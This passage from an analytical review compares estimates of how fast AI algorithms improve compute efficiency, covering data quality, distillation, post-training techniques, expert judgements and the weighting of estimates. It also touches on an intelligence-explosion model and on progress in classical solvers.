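Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, finds the argument plausible but is not convinced that it holds quantitatively. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Their exclusions may have been incomplete, and would not have removed the effect of ordinary web-text filtering. These studies are therefore stronger evidence against explanations based on distillation and synthetic data than against those based on data quality in general. Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year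 before his review, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than methods whose gains grow with compute do.

### Combining old and new designs with old and new data

Millidge proposed separating the two causes by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published model recipe and a public text collection, and they trained combinations of the two from scratch. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected as likely to improve a model.

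Training runs used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The researchers compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Yearly factor | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 0.18 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 0.09 |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 0.20 |

The gains from the new data and the new recipe overlap a good deal. Multiplying them would give a 44× reduction in compute, or 1.9× a year, but using both together gave only about 15×. The two effects were therefore far from independent for compute, which is the measure a forecaster needs. The researchers describe them as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

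The joint rate of 1.57× a year is well below the usual 3×, partly because every run used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and context length, so the experiment leaves out progress in both. The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a later and more varied collection, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal documents were of little use for these tests. A coding benchmark might have ranked the collections differently.

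The relative gains from better data and better design could also change with scale. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, so it benefits a lot from strict filtering. A large model needs more text than strict filtering leaves, and repeating a small, clean collection dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. Many design improvements mainly make large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and experiments with small models cannot measure that benefit.

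The result supports Millidge's claims for small models and ordinary web text, but does not address those about synthetic data, expert-written answers or reinforcement learning environments. Most of the newer collections are also selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and the gains from filtering a fixed archive are limited.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually count the compute used to train the small model (the student) but not the larger model it learns from (the teacher). When researchers use these figures to measure progress, the missing compute appears as a gain in efficiency.

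An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT with half as many layers and 40% fewer parameters (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*). It learned from the probabilities that BERT assigned to possible missing words, which contain more information than the correct word alone. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, against 79.5 for BERT, or 97% of BERT's score. Epoch AI says that training DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

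The 3% figure appears to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained version of BERT, rather than with BERT itself. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. They compared this with RoBERTa's 1,024 GPUs for a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours, which gives a ratio of 2.9%. They did not report the compute used to train BERT, and the saving relative to BERT was probably smaller.

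Even if the 3% were right, the saving would depend on who paid for the teacher. Let T be the teacher's training compute, so that each student takes 0.03 × T. If n students share one teacher, the full cost of each is

T / n + 0.03 × T

| Students per teacher | Full cost of each student | Saving relative to T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 × T | none |
| 10 | 0.13 × T | 7.7× |
| 100 | 0.04 × T | 25× |
| Teacher not counted | 0.03 × T | 33× |

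DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, but it also started training with parameters copied from every other BERT layer. When Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed any single part of the training objective.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training in a controlled study of students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had uses beyond training one student, and only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training reached a loss at least as low as distillation.

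The need for a teacher is also why distillation does little to raise the frontier. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, and a student can match the resulting model with 10^24. This tenfold saving would not make the next 10^25 run equivalent to 10^26 effective FLOP, because no model of that quality exists yet to act as its teacher.

The limit is not absolute, since Busbridge and colleagues found that student models sometimes outperformed their teachers. A laboratory can also use a very large model to train a smaller one, then improve the smaller model in other ways. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5.

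For recent models, the saving varies greatly with the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Compared with ordinary training, distillation saved several-fold compute on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores also fell at different speeds as the students got smaller:

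| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored less than 5 points below its teacher on MATH but more than 22 points below it on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

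### Post-training techniques

Distillation often takes place in post-training, along with many other techniques that improve a finished base model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated the compute-equivalent gain (another name for the compute efficiency gain) from each.

In one example, a model wrote 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, chose the best. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier did better than the 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 26×. Many of the other estimates are also lower limits, because they come from cases where a small improved model outperformed a large ordinary one.

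| Technique | Gain on some benchmarks | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools such as a calculator | over 20× | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9× | none | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training the verifier on each step of a solution | about 8× | 0.001% | unchanged |
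| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10× | 2.5% | unchanged |

Epoch AI summarises the typical gain from a single technique as equivalent to a 5× to 30× increase in compute. The review by Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results, and they had little confidence in any individual estimate. A gain can also be very narrow. Training a model on human feedback improved instruction following as much as a compute increase of over 3,900× would, but brought no gain on many other language tests.

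The largest estimated gains depend on extrapolation. Google made Minerva by further training an existing model on scientific papers with the mathematical notation kept intact. Its 8-billion-parameter version outperformed an ordinary model 67 times its size on MATH. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and estimated a gain of 1,700× on MATH but only 5× on GSM8K, an easier mathematics test. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the MATH estimate to 1.2 million×. They considered some of these values implausibly high and thought the linear assumption probably described score growth poorly.

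Reasoning models brought a more general improvement. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The gain on GPQA was about 9×. They repeated this for two mathematics benchmarks and for a pair of Claude models. Most results fell between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

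Training accounts for only part of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could compare the two modes. They concluded that reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally. If the split is equal in orders of magnitude, each contributed roughly 3×. Even without extended reasoning, the model wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, so some of the 3× credited to training may come from longer answers.

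The pairing of models is also uncertain. Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. They also ignored pre-training improvements within the GPT series, which may have made the estimated gain too low. Reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

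### From single gains to a yearly rate

Gains from different techniques overlap in practice, so multiplying them overstates the total. Six techniques that each save 5× would together save more than 15,000× if their gains were independent. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, added six improvements to a simpler version. Together they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, a compute-equivalent gain of about 6×. Three of the six lowered the score slightly when DeepMind added them. Some techniques also replace older ones. For example, a model trained to reason at length probably gains little from being prompted to think step by step.

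The yearly rate also depends on how many years the gain is spread over. If the 10× gain from reasoning models is assigned entirely to the year they appeared, it multiplies that year's progress by 10. If it is spread over the five and a half years between GPT-2 and o1, it multiplies each year's progress by only 1.5. Neither figure predicts when another improvement of that size will come.

In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader argued that distillation brings a single gain, after which small models improve only as fast as their teachers. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, replied that better teachers allow ever smaller students to reach a given level. But Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, because the teacher's outputs were too hard for the student to learn.

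Secrecy about post-training compute makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it did a year earlier but doesn't disclose this, outside researchers may credit all of the model's improvement to better methods. Even if the developer publishes its total training compute, a small increase in the total can hide a large shift towards post-training. According to Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

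Epoch AI's review gives only one yearly figure for post-training, 3×, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning, so it is weak evidence. The review also mentions a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, which found that better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. If so, an efficiency gain measured in a small reinforcement learning run would not hold for a large one.

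### Byrnes's breakdown of language-model progress

Byrnes sorts the improvements in language models into five categories instead of looking for a single rate. He has no experience training them and presents his numbers as rough guesses.

| Category | His estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning methods since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction | under 10× in total, or about 1.3× a year |
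| Methods that make long contexts practical | important, but no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware and training set-ups | up to 20× over a careless first version, perhaps 3× later on |
| Better data, including distillation | important, but no overall figure |
| New kinds of training and abilities, such as reinforcement learning and tool use | not really measurable as efficiency |

The first estimate combines about 3× for mixture of experts, under 1.5× for several smaller changes and 2× for others that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not test. He expects gains from hardware tuning to reach a ceiling, because no developer can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

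He disagrees with the headline rates mainly over how much core methods have improved. He attributes most of the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues to the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. He also doubts Dario Amodei's estimate of 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses might drop from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they may count this as a 1.5× gain from better algorithms, but the estimate of physical compute already includes it. A commenter collected figures that fit this account. Training used 46% of chip capacity for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so engineers seem mostly to have prevented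 losses as systems grew.

Other readers objected that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not an average over seven years. He had cited 1.68× a year for 2020. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68× to 4× between 2020 and 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120×, compared with about 1,000× at a constant 4×. Byrnes doubts that progress accelerated so much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. Even 120× is far above Byrnes's estimate for core methods, but Amodei may also be counting gains from better data.

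Byrnes's treatment of post-training can also be disputed. One reader pointed out that reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one without it, so its benefit can be expressed as a saving in compute, as in Ho and Berg's 10× estimate. The same reader counted synthetic data as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. A narrow definition of algorithms can therefore give a low rate of algorithmic progress even if the total saving from algorithms, data and post-training is large.

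As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes suggests one possible breakdown:

| Source | Saving | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.3× |
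| Better learning methods | 5× | 1.3× |
| Tuning for hardware and set-up | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Total | 600× | 2.5× |

Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is 100×, or 1.9× a year (0.29 OOM). Byrnes chose the individual factors to fit the total rather than measuring them, so the comparison shows only that his account is possible. The comparison also covers a small model at a fixed level of ability, so it provides little evidence about methods that help only in much larger training runs.

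## Expert judgement and the range of baseline rates

None of the studies so far measures all of frontier training, so choosing a single rate requires judgement. Several well-informed people have published estimates, ranging from about 4× to 20× a year. They know the studies' weaknesses, and at least one has access to unpublished results. But their estimates draw largely on the same few measurements, so they are not independent evidence.

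### Who gave a figure, and on what basis

In Epoch AI's review of February 2026, Anson Ho estimated software progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His figure covers all training compute, including post-training. He doubts that several methods would give rates of several times a year by coincidence, and he notes that comparisons of individual models and figures from AI companies fit such rates. But he calls the evidence shoddy and says his number might change from one day to the next. Less than a year earlier, in May 2025, he had informally credited software with about half of recent progress, equivalent to 4.5× a year.

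Ho led the work behind three of the seven estimates in his review, so he knows their flaws well but is not an outside judge. His 10× estimate is close to the product of 3× for pre-training and 3× for post-training, but he does not derive it that way, and the post-training figure is a guess that Anthropic did not explain.

In December 2025, Aaron Scher published an overall estimate for MIRI that catch-up algorithmic progress would be 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. His own fitted lines gave 16× to 60× a year, and he chose a value near the bottom of that range after considering the rest of the literature. Before the analysis, he had believed the rate was 3×.

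MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and Scher helped write the proposed international agreement that *The Closing Window* bases its analysis on. This interest could push his estimate either way, because fast progress is a reason to act early but also means that a limit on training compute would soon stop working.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Based on his estimate of algorithmic progress, Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval of about 4× to 63×. Shah had criticised Scher's method, and Scher in turn criticised the 2025 benchmark study that Shah co-authored. Shah expects this target to overstate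 true catch-up progress, but he agrees that 3× is too low. The deadline for both predictions was September 2026. Checking them requires scores from the same version of the index, because its mix of benchmarks changes over time.

Ho and Scher also disagree less than their central figures suggest. In orders of magnitude per year, Ho's interval is 1.0 ± 0.7 and Scher's is 1.3 ± 1.0. If we treat both as normal distributions on that scale, the chance that the rate is below 3× a year is 17% under Ho's estimate and 15% under Scher's.

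In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year". As Anthropic's chief executive, he sees experiments that outsiders don't. He writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Two 2× improvements in a year, or seven or eight 1.2× improvements, would combine to give about 4×.

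It is unclear whether his figure of 4× a year includes cheaper hardware. He starts from 1.68× a year, which he says his team published in 2020 and which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classification. He then says that progress has probably sped up since, and that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware. Later in the essay he uses 4× as the yearly fall in training cost. If the 4× includes hardware improving at the 1.3× a year that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites, about 3.1× a year remains for algorithms.

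Amodei also wrote the essay to argue that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek was no reason to relax American export controls on chips. Assuming a faster trend makes DeepSeek's achievement look less remarkable. He reasoned that at 4× a year, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost three to four times less to train. DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by about 2× on the scaling curve, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

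A forecaster who reviewed the available evidence in May 2025 reached a similar rate using a different method. Studies of text prediction and broad knowledge tests mostly gave 2.5× to 3.5× a year, while results in mathematics and coding gave more than 10×. He combined these into an estimate of about 4×, then raised it to 6.3× to allow for methods whose gains grow with scale. Two researchers he consulted, including Ho, thought that software and physical compute contributed about equally, which implies about 4.5× a year for software because physical compute was growing at 4.5×. He expected progress by human researchers to slow from 2028, as annual growth in research staff fell from 50% to 10%.

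### Reports that repeat earlier estimates

Official and academic reports can make a rate look better supported than it is, because they often cite the same study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year and a central figure of 3×, citing a single 2024 study for both. The range matches the March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues, whose 95% interval was 1.8× to 6.3×. Their revised data gave a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64×.

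The same report says that progress at the upper end of its range could reduce the compute needed for a given capability by 10× to 100× by 2030. But 6× a year would reduce it about 1,300-fold over four years. A reduction of 10× to 100× over that period corresponds to 1.8× to 3.2× a year, which is in the lower half of the range.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also used 3× a year for language models. For image classification, game-playing and language modelling together, it gave a tenfold gain every two to five years, or 0.2 to 0.5 OOM a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a 97.7% reduction in compute for image classification, which is the same result as Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain.

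*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the newer estimate of 6× a year for algorithmic progress but makes a more cautious assumption. It assumes that effective compute grows 10× a year and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4×, which leaves 2.5×, or 0.40 OOM, for algorithms. With the 6× estimate, effective compute would grow 24× a year.

### Cotra's assumption of 2020

Experts can also underestimate the rate of progress. In her 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain and with evolution. She assumed that this requirement would halve about every two and a half years as algorithms improved, a rate of 0.12 OOM (1.3×) a year. The 16-month halving time for image classification was already known. According to Epoch AI, she chose a slower rate partly because progress on benchmarks may overstate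 progress on useful work.

The later estimate of 3× a year for text prediction is four times Cotra's rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year. Over ten years, algorithms become 16 times as efficient at her rate and 59,000 times as efficient at 3× a year. Her median date for human-level AI was around 2050. Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later analysis which found that she had underestimated the growth of effective compute. According to Epoch AI, her low rate of software progress alone may have made her date more than a decade too late, and her most recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

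### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates from slowest to fastest. All rates are in OOM per year, and intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Domain | Period | Training stage | Design | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI in general | From 2020 | All | Judgement | 0.12 | none |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Text models | 2019–2025 | Pre-training | Retraining | 0.20 | none |
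| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 2012–2019 | All | Retraining | 0.23 | none |
| Forethought, at 10^18 FLOP | Text | 2017–2025 | Pre-training | Retraining | 0.27 | none |
| Byrnes, GPT-2 to nanochat | Text models | 2019–2026 | All | Cost comparison | 0.29 | none |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised | Text | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Retraining, extrapolated | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.41 (sensitivity range) |
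| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 2012–2022 | All | Statistical model | 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.90 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Text | 2019–2026 | Pre-training | Contest, fixed loss | 0.41 | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical model | 0.48 | 0.18 to 1.81 |
| Anthropic | Language models | Not stated | Post-training | Judgement | 0.48 | none |
| "Secret Sauce" study | Benchmark | 2022–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 0.54 | 0.14 to 1.05 (across samples) |
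| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Software tasks | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 0.55 | 0.29 to 1.57 |
| Amodei | Language models | About 2025 | Not stated | Judgement | 0.60 | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), model families | Benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.70 (across families, according to Epoch AI) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), least compute | Benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fitted lines | 1.00 | 0.30 to 2.60 (across levels) |
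| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Language models | About 2026 | All | Judgement | 1.00 | 0.30 to 1.70 (80%) |
| MIRI, median | Benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fitted lines | 1.21 | 0.32 to 4.48 (across levels) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | Benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 1.30 | 0.85 to 1.60 |
| Scher, for MIRI | Language models | 2026 | All | Judgement | 1.30 | 0.30 to 2.30 (80%) |
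| MIRI, weighted mean | Benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fitted lines | 1.76 | none |

Every measured rate above 0.6 comes from benchmark scores of models released since 2023, while every estimate from retraining is below 0.4. The two groups differ in too many ways for the table alone to show what causes the gap.

### What accounts for the spread

It helps to find pairs of estimates that differ in one respect and are otherwise as alike as possible.

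| Cause | Pair of estimates | Rates (OOM a year) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical assumptions | 2025 benchmark study, with the lowest and highest effect of date relative to compute | 0.43 and 1.30 | 0.9 |
| Period | Same study, before and after April 2024 | 0.2 and 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Threshold | MIRI's weighted mean, without and with index level 45 | 1.39 and 1.76 | 0.4 |
| Catch-up or frontier | 2025 benchmark study, leading models and cheapest models at each level | 0.77 and 1.00 | 0.2 |
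| Post-training | Gain from reasoning training, spread over two and a half years | none and 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. More compute accounted for about 0.27 units a year of the overall trend. Subtracting this from both rates, dividing by their average slope of 0.168 and exponentiating gives algorithmic progress of 1.6× a year before the break and 12× a year after it. This calculation assumes that compute grew equally fast in both periods. A real acceleration could explain much of the difference between old and new studies, but the evidence for the break is weak and does not establish one.

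The assumed effect of compute is a better-documented cause of the range. Changing that assumption moves the estimate from 2.7× to 20× a year with the same models and scores. The distinction between catch-up and frontier progress matters a great deal in principle but has a surprisingly small effect in this dataset. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis, which might have hidden some of the difference, but including those models gave similar results.

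The estimate for post-training is the least certain. It is based on the assumption that half of the tenfold gain from reasoning models came from training. If a similar advance came every year, post-training would contribute 0.5 OOM a year instead of 0.2.

Some of the estimates in the long table contradict each other. The two image-classification studies give halving times of 16 and 7.7 months at nearly the same accuracy over largely the same period, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The 2025 benchmark study's results of 2.7× and 20× also conflict, since they are estimates of the same quantity from the same dataset.

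For text prediction, Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year conflicts only mildly with the 2.1× from the revised LSTM experiments. The experiments leave out some improvements, and the wide interval around the 3× estimate includes 2.1×. The results of the NanoGPT contest and the LSTM experiments conflict more sharply on how much progress there has been at a fixed scale since the Transformer.

In the most commonly quoted pair of rates, 3× is a pre-training rate for text prediction since 2012, and 60× is a catch-up rate for benchmark scores since 2023. *The Closing Window* puts both in one range, which is reasonable for a government that wants to know how soon a compute limit might fail. But because the two rates measure different things, the range does not represent uncertainty about a single quantity, and its midpoint is not a best estimate of one.

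### Combining estimates by weight

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI combined four rates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He needed the rate at which AI systems become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, so he gave half the weight to an estimate based on inference prices, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed. Because that estimate covers a few open models over a short period, he split the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency. The rates are in natural-log points a year.

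| Estimate | Rate | Weight | Rate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, 3.22× a year | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.585 |
| Text prediction, halving every 8.4 months | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.165 |
| LSTM experiments, gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.015 |
| Image classification, halving every 9 months | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.153 |
| Pooled rate | | | 0.918 |

Dividing 0.918 by 2.303 gives 0.40 OOM a year, or 2.5×. This equals the image-classification rate only by coincidence, because the estimate from prices raises the average by almost the same amount as the estimate from the LSTM experiments lowers it.

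The third row covers only the 2.6× gain that did not depend on scale, out of a total gain of 6,930× in the first version of the LSTM study. The other three rates include gains that depend on scale, so the average mixes two definitions. There is a case for using the smaller number, since Tadepalli's model holds compute fixed, and gains that depend on growing compute would then stop.

Other choices of weights give noticeably different rates. The last column shows each rate divided by 0.86, Tadepalli's estimate of the yearly growth in research staff at leading laboratories, which is also in natural-log points. He calls this ratio the efficiency return.

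| Choice | Natural-log points a year | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 0.40 | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Four equal weights | 0.79 | 0.34 | 2.2× | 0.92 |
| Three training estimates only, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.9× | 0.78 |
| No LSTM row: 1/2 on prices, 1/4 each on text and images | 1.06 | 0.46 | 2.9× | 1.24 |
| Tadepalli's weights, with the full 6,930× in the LSTM row | 1.04 | 0.45 | 2.8× | 1.21 |
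| Tadepalli's weights, with Anson Ho's 10× in place of prices | 1.48 | 0.64 | 4.4× | 1.73 |

A forecaster interested in training compute has no reason to keep half the weight on inference prices. Of the alternatives here, using only the three training estimates comes closest to what that forecaster needs, but one of the three is the very low scale-independent rate. Using only the text and image studies, equally weighted, gives 0.41 OOM (2.6×) a year.

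The result also depends on the type of average. Tadepalli used an ordinary weighted mean, in which the rate of 0.09 can lower the result only slightly. A weighted geometric mean is much more sensitive to very small values, and for the same four rates it would be 0.71, or 2.0× a year.

His uncertainty range is probably too narrow. He averaged the uncertainties within the four sources, which gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 2.02 natural-log points, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year. This leaves out the disagreement between the sources, and one of the four rates lies far outside the interval. Adding that disagreement would raise the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate from 0.40 to about 1.0, almost entirely because of the 0.09. Including that rate therefore affects the uncertainty even more than it affects the average.

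Weighting cannot correct an error that several sources share. Ho and colleagues produced both the 2024 text estimate and the 2025 benchmark estimates, and Anson Ho's 10× figure draws on both, so weighting each separately would count much of the same evidence more than once. It is safer to decide first which quantity the forecast depends on, then combine only estimates of that quantity and treat related studies as one source.

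### How much can depend on the rate

Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion, which he defines as progress that keeps accelerating even though compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In his model, this requires AI systems to become efficient fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and to take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck.

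The first condition holds when the efficiency return is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the amount of AI research a given stock of computers can do. With research staff growing at 0.86, the break-even rate of efficiency progress is 0.37 OOM, or about 2.4×, a year. Tadepalli's 0.40 is just above this. Four equal weights would put the rate just below break-even, so his central result depends on a choice of weights about which reasonable people could disagree.

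He drew 200,000 random combinations of the model's six inputs, taking each input from a range based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the combinations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli then calculated how much of the variance in this yes-or-no outcome would disappear, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%. The next largest share was 11%, for the growth of research staff, and learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. These shares depend on how wide a range he gave each input, so they could change if he used the wider range suggested by the disagreement among his sources.

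He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rates come from different periods, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Anson Ho's rate of 10× a year would give an efficiency return of 2.7, far above the threshold. But Ho leans towards thinking an explosion won't happen, because he suspects that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs and would not continue without them.

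## How the rate differs between domains

Nearly all the rates so far come from image classification or language models. A forecaster interested in robots, scientific research or AI in general has to decide whether such a rate also holds there. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in several other fields, and their results range from no progress to about twice the rate in image classification. But they used different methods, and the choice of method can affect a rate as much as the field does.

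### Three meanings of transfer

When forecasters speak of transfer between domains, they mean a ratio of rates. If algorithms improve by r_A OOM a year in a field that someone has measured, and by r_B in the field of interest, then

multiplier = r_B / r_A

The multiplier for another field equals the halving time in the measured field divided by the halving time in the other field. It applies to orders of magnitude (OOM), not to yearly factors. With a baseline of 0.40 OOM (2.5×) a year, a multiplier of 0.5 gives 0.20 OOM (1.6×) a year.

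Engineers also say that a technique transfers when it works in a new field. The relevant measure is then the technique's compute efficiency gain in each field. A technique that cuts the compute needed by 10× for text and 3× for images adds 1 OOM to the total for text and about 0.5 OOM for images. Each gain counts only once, so the yearly rates also depend on how often each field finds or borrows new techniques.

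In machine learning, "transfer" usually refers to knowledge a trained model carries from one task to another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Danny Hernandez and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and then on Python code. They calculated how much more code a model would have needed to do equally well without the text. This is a saving in data at one point in time, and it adds to the yearly rate of progress in code only if it grows from one year's models to the next.

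### Solvers, chess and other classical algorithms

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. Mixed-integer programming is a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Koch and colleagues (2022) ran modern solvers on old computers and solvers from about 2001 on new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu report that computers became about 20 times faster over some 20 years. Better algorithms made linear programs about 9 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster. These gains equal 0.05 and 0.09 OOM a year, respectively.

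Other sources give much faster progress for mixed-integer programming. Hernandez and Brown looked at successive releases of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on 1,892 problems. On the same hardware, speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, which is 0.28 OOM a year. A statistics paper, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), cites a speed-up of 780,000× between 1991 and 2015, not counting faster computers, which is 0.25 OOM a year. The two estimates may not be independent, since doubling every 13 months for 21 years gives about 680,000×, which is close to the paper's figure.

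The choice of test problems is a likelier cause of the difference than a slowdown. If solvers gained no more than 50× after 2001, they must have gained at least 16,000× in the ten years before, or 0.42 OOM a year, but Hernandez and Brown found the pace surprisingly steady. Researchers can calculate an exact speed-up only for problems that both solvers finish, and much of the progress was on problems that the old solvers could not finish. According to Ho and colleagues, 62% of the problems in a recent benchmark went from taking more than 24 hours to taking 104 seconds on average over 20 years. That is at least an 800-fold improvement, although faster computers may account for part of it.

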